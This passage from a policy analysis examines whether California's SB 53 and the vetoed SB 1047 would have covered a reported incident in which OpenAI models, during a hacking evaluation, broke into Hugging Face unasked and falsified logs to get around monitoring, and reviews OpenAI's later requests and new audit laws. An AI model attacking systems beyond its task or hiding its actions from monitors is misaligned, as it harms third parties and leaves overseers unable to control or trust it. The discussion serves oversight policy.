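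The fourth clause comes closer to fitting. Its exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's account, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. Unless the test was also meant to find out whether the models would hide things from OpenAI, the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Falsifying logs also looks very much like deception to get around monitoring.

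The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that cheating on a test is far less serious than an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The Attorney General could reply that a much worse attack might begin the same way, with a large group of agents breaking into a company unasked and covering up part of what they did. No court has decided this question. Snow gave his opinion before METR and Redwood published their findings, so the office may not have considered the logs.

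A spokesperson for the office defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That makes sense for an ordinary breach, such as the theft of a customer list. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control, and several had done so here.

Legislators made this gap more likely in September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell reported that legislators had weakened a duty to report hacking. If the amendments narrowed the loss-of-control category, the earlier wording would have required OpenAI to report the July attack.

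Even if the incident was not reportable, OpenAI could owe a penalty for skipping a safeguard promised in its framework. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. The published research is unlikely to help him much in determining whether OpenAI skipped a safeguard, because the researchers had agreed not to look at the company's safeguards.

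### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hacking, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill never became law, so no court interpreted it. His claim assumes that each model's training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, which OpenAI is not known to have confirmed. If both are true, Wiener has a good case that the bill would have required the hacking to be reported, and a weaker case that it would have prevented it.

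SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI had asked its models to attack test targets, not Hugging Face, so the attack on Hugging Face fits the first description, and the failure of the test environment fits the second. The definition did not require anyone to have been hurt, and it had no exception for tests.

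The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the hack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. A court might have agreed, but agents that get into other companies' systems can do damage they couldn't do inside a test. Most developers would probably have reported an attack like this rather than risk losing that argument. If the irregular activity in May gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had occurred, the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed well before the attack on Hugging Face.

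The duty of care is harder to apply. SB 1047 required a safety assessment before a developer used a model and banned using one that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither rule applied if the developer used the model only for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was evaluating its models when they got out. The Attorney General could have argued that the evaluation wasn't reasonable because the test environment was too weak, but Anthropic and other developers had wanted the freedom to do this kind of testing.

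A more general duty applied from before training began, with no exception for tests. The developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm. As far as anyone knows, the hack was not itself a critical harm, because it caused far less than $500 million in damage. A court would have had to decide whether running such a test with those protections had created an unreasonable risk of a disaster on that scale. If so, the harm to Hugging Face would have been enough to trigger a percentage penalty.

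Calvin thought that SB 1047's audits and extra safety duties could have helped prevent incidents like this one. They might have, but developers would have had to hire an auditor only once a year from January 2026, so the first report on OpenAI might not have been ready by July. The auditor would still have had a legal right to see unredacted material. The earlier, stricter version of SB 53 would not have helped here, because its audits, which were later removed, would not have started until 2030, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature.

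Wiener's opinion of SB 53 changed over the year. In February he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, just after the hack, he told KQED he still considered the law strong but expected to do more. By September he thought giving up SB 1047 for a narrower law had been a mistake. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, agreed. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead.

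Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. That would also regulate how developers train their models, so he and Wiener now disagreed mainly about which government should write the rules.

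### A harm without a customer

The attack happened during OpenAI's own test. It did not result from a customer's request, another business's use of the models, or misuse by anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market at the time, but the stronger model had never left the company.

This is a problem for the view that the law should punish people who misuse AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law is aimed at people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI had not told its models to attack a real company. In 2024, investors had treated this gap in the criminal law as science fiction.

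Newsom's argument in his veto message for regulating AI by its use also fits this case poorly. Lawmakers could treat OpenAI's test as a high-risk use and write a sensible rule for tests of hacking ability. But that rule would apply to the developer during development, so in practice it would regulate development rather than use.

The incident also gives some support to the other side. Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own models, which is the kind of result investors had in mind when they recommended spending on defence. Hugging Face could also try to recover its losses in court under existing negligence law, without either of Wiener's bills. But the state and the next potential victim would not have learned from either the defences or a lawsuit that a developer had lost control of its models.

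### What OpenAI asked California to change

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI wrote that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

OpenAI made two requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

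That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face almost perfectly, but it might miss worse attacks. If a court read it literally, it would not cover a model that switched off a substation without reading any confidential data.

OpenAI proposed better wording on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model under development gets past the organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the substation. But the notice would go to the victim, not the state, and Lehane left reporting to the government for a future federal law.

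A duty to notify also does little unless the developer knows what its models are doing. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. Monitoring during tests was the more useful of OpenAI's ideas because it might have shortened that delay or stopped the attack.

California does not appear to have adopted the amendment. OpenAI published its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that there was enough time to pass it. None of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September was described as changing SB 53, and two months later the Carnegie report still listed fuller incident reporting as something for California to work on.

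Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is true only of part of the law. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers which models and developers the law applies to. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in July, so legislators would have to change that definition themselves.

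### SB 813 and AB 1405

OpenAI's September endorsements had a better outcome. They included two bills on independent assessment that the legislature had already passed, and Newsom had signed both by 15 September.

According to Lehane, AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems to register and sets rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

SB 813 deals with how AI safety should be assessed and who is qualified to do it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January 2027. The state will recognise "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

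*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes two kinds of standard. One would test whether a system met the minimum required by California law, and the other whether it went well beyond that. Verification organisations would be auditors qualified to judge the higher standard. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 did, and missing a standard would not by itself make a company liable. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill at that stage.

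SB 813 does not require developers to hire an outside assessor, so the phrase "requiring independent audits" in CBS News's headline about the new laws overstates this one. If another model escapes from a test in 2027, its developer can still refuse an outside investigation, or limit one as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The bill should make it easier to tell a serious assessment from a superficial one. A later law that required assessments could also draw on existing standards and qualified assessors.

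### Why did OpenAI change its mind?

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The company's behaviour gives this explanation some support. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web. It also began monitoring everything its new model Astra does, including its written reasoning, without waiting for a law to require it. These measures took time and computing power, so they are stronger evidence than a press release.

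Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a less flattering reading, that OpenAI advertises how capable its unreleased models are by describing them as dangerous hackers, then takes credit for slowing them down. The timing fits this reading, because OpenAI needed to repair its reputation after the attack. Its claim to have supported SB 53 fits too. Calvin called that claim "a little funny" because he remembered how the company had behaved while the legislature was considering the bill. Calvin still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was new to many policymakers.

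The third interpretation is that the new duties could help established companies commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the duties could form a "moat", because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. Some of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI. It said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a year earlier it had warned Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs as large firms can.

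Andreessen Horowitz had made the old claim that regulation protects the biggest companies against both of Wiener's bills. The claim depends on costs that do not shrink with company size. Suppose monitoring costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but only 0.1% for one with $20 billion. A developer that trains smaller models has less to monitor, though, so some of the cost would shrink.

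The barrier to competition would mostly keep out companies that are already large. SB 53's fuller duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wanted federal safety rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He denied wanting to entrench incumbents. OpenAI's August request might have extended monitoring duties to smaller frontier developers, since SB 53 has some rules for them. But even these companies can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A startup that adapts someone else's model would have no duties. Kimura's argument would be stronger if legislators later lowered the thresholds, and he made it partly with that possibility in mind.

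OpenAI's record also makes it less likely that its main motive was to hold back competitors. SB 1047 would have imposed expensive rules on developers in 2024, and OpenAI fought it. In 2025 OpenAI asked for a way around California's requirements. The motive could be more recent, since a company may discover a rule's advantages after it has paid to comply. Kimura himself thought the request might protect both the public and OpenAI.

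The July attack gave OpenAI new evidence and damaged its reputation at the same time, so timing alone cannot show which of the two motivated the company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails", and noted that some of them had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

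### What other companies and investors said

The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53. This is right if it means asking for a specific amendment after the attacks, but Anthropic had already listed improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill in 2025.

Anthropic had also called for binding federal rules in June 2026, before the July disclosures. Under the framework it published that month, an independent evaluator would see a developer's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish a review. Except to protect confidential information, the developer generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing concerns about its conduct. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood would have fallen well short of these requirements. But the strongest remedy Amodei proposed, blocking or reversing a model's release, would not have helped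 Hugging Face, because there was no release to block for the stronger of OpenAI's two models.

Meta disclosed its own incident but is not known to have asked for a change in the law. Google, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz are not known to have commented on SB 53 after the attacks. Some employees went further than their companies. More than 1,100 people who work in AI asked the federal government that summer for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, who worked at Google DeepMind, told Business Insider that government intervention was still needed despite OpenAI's voluntary pause. The employee said only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and questioned whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.
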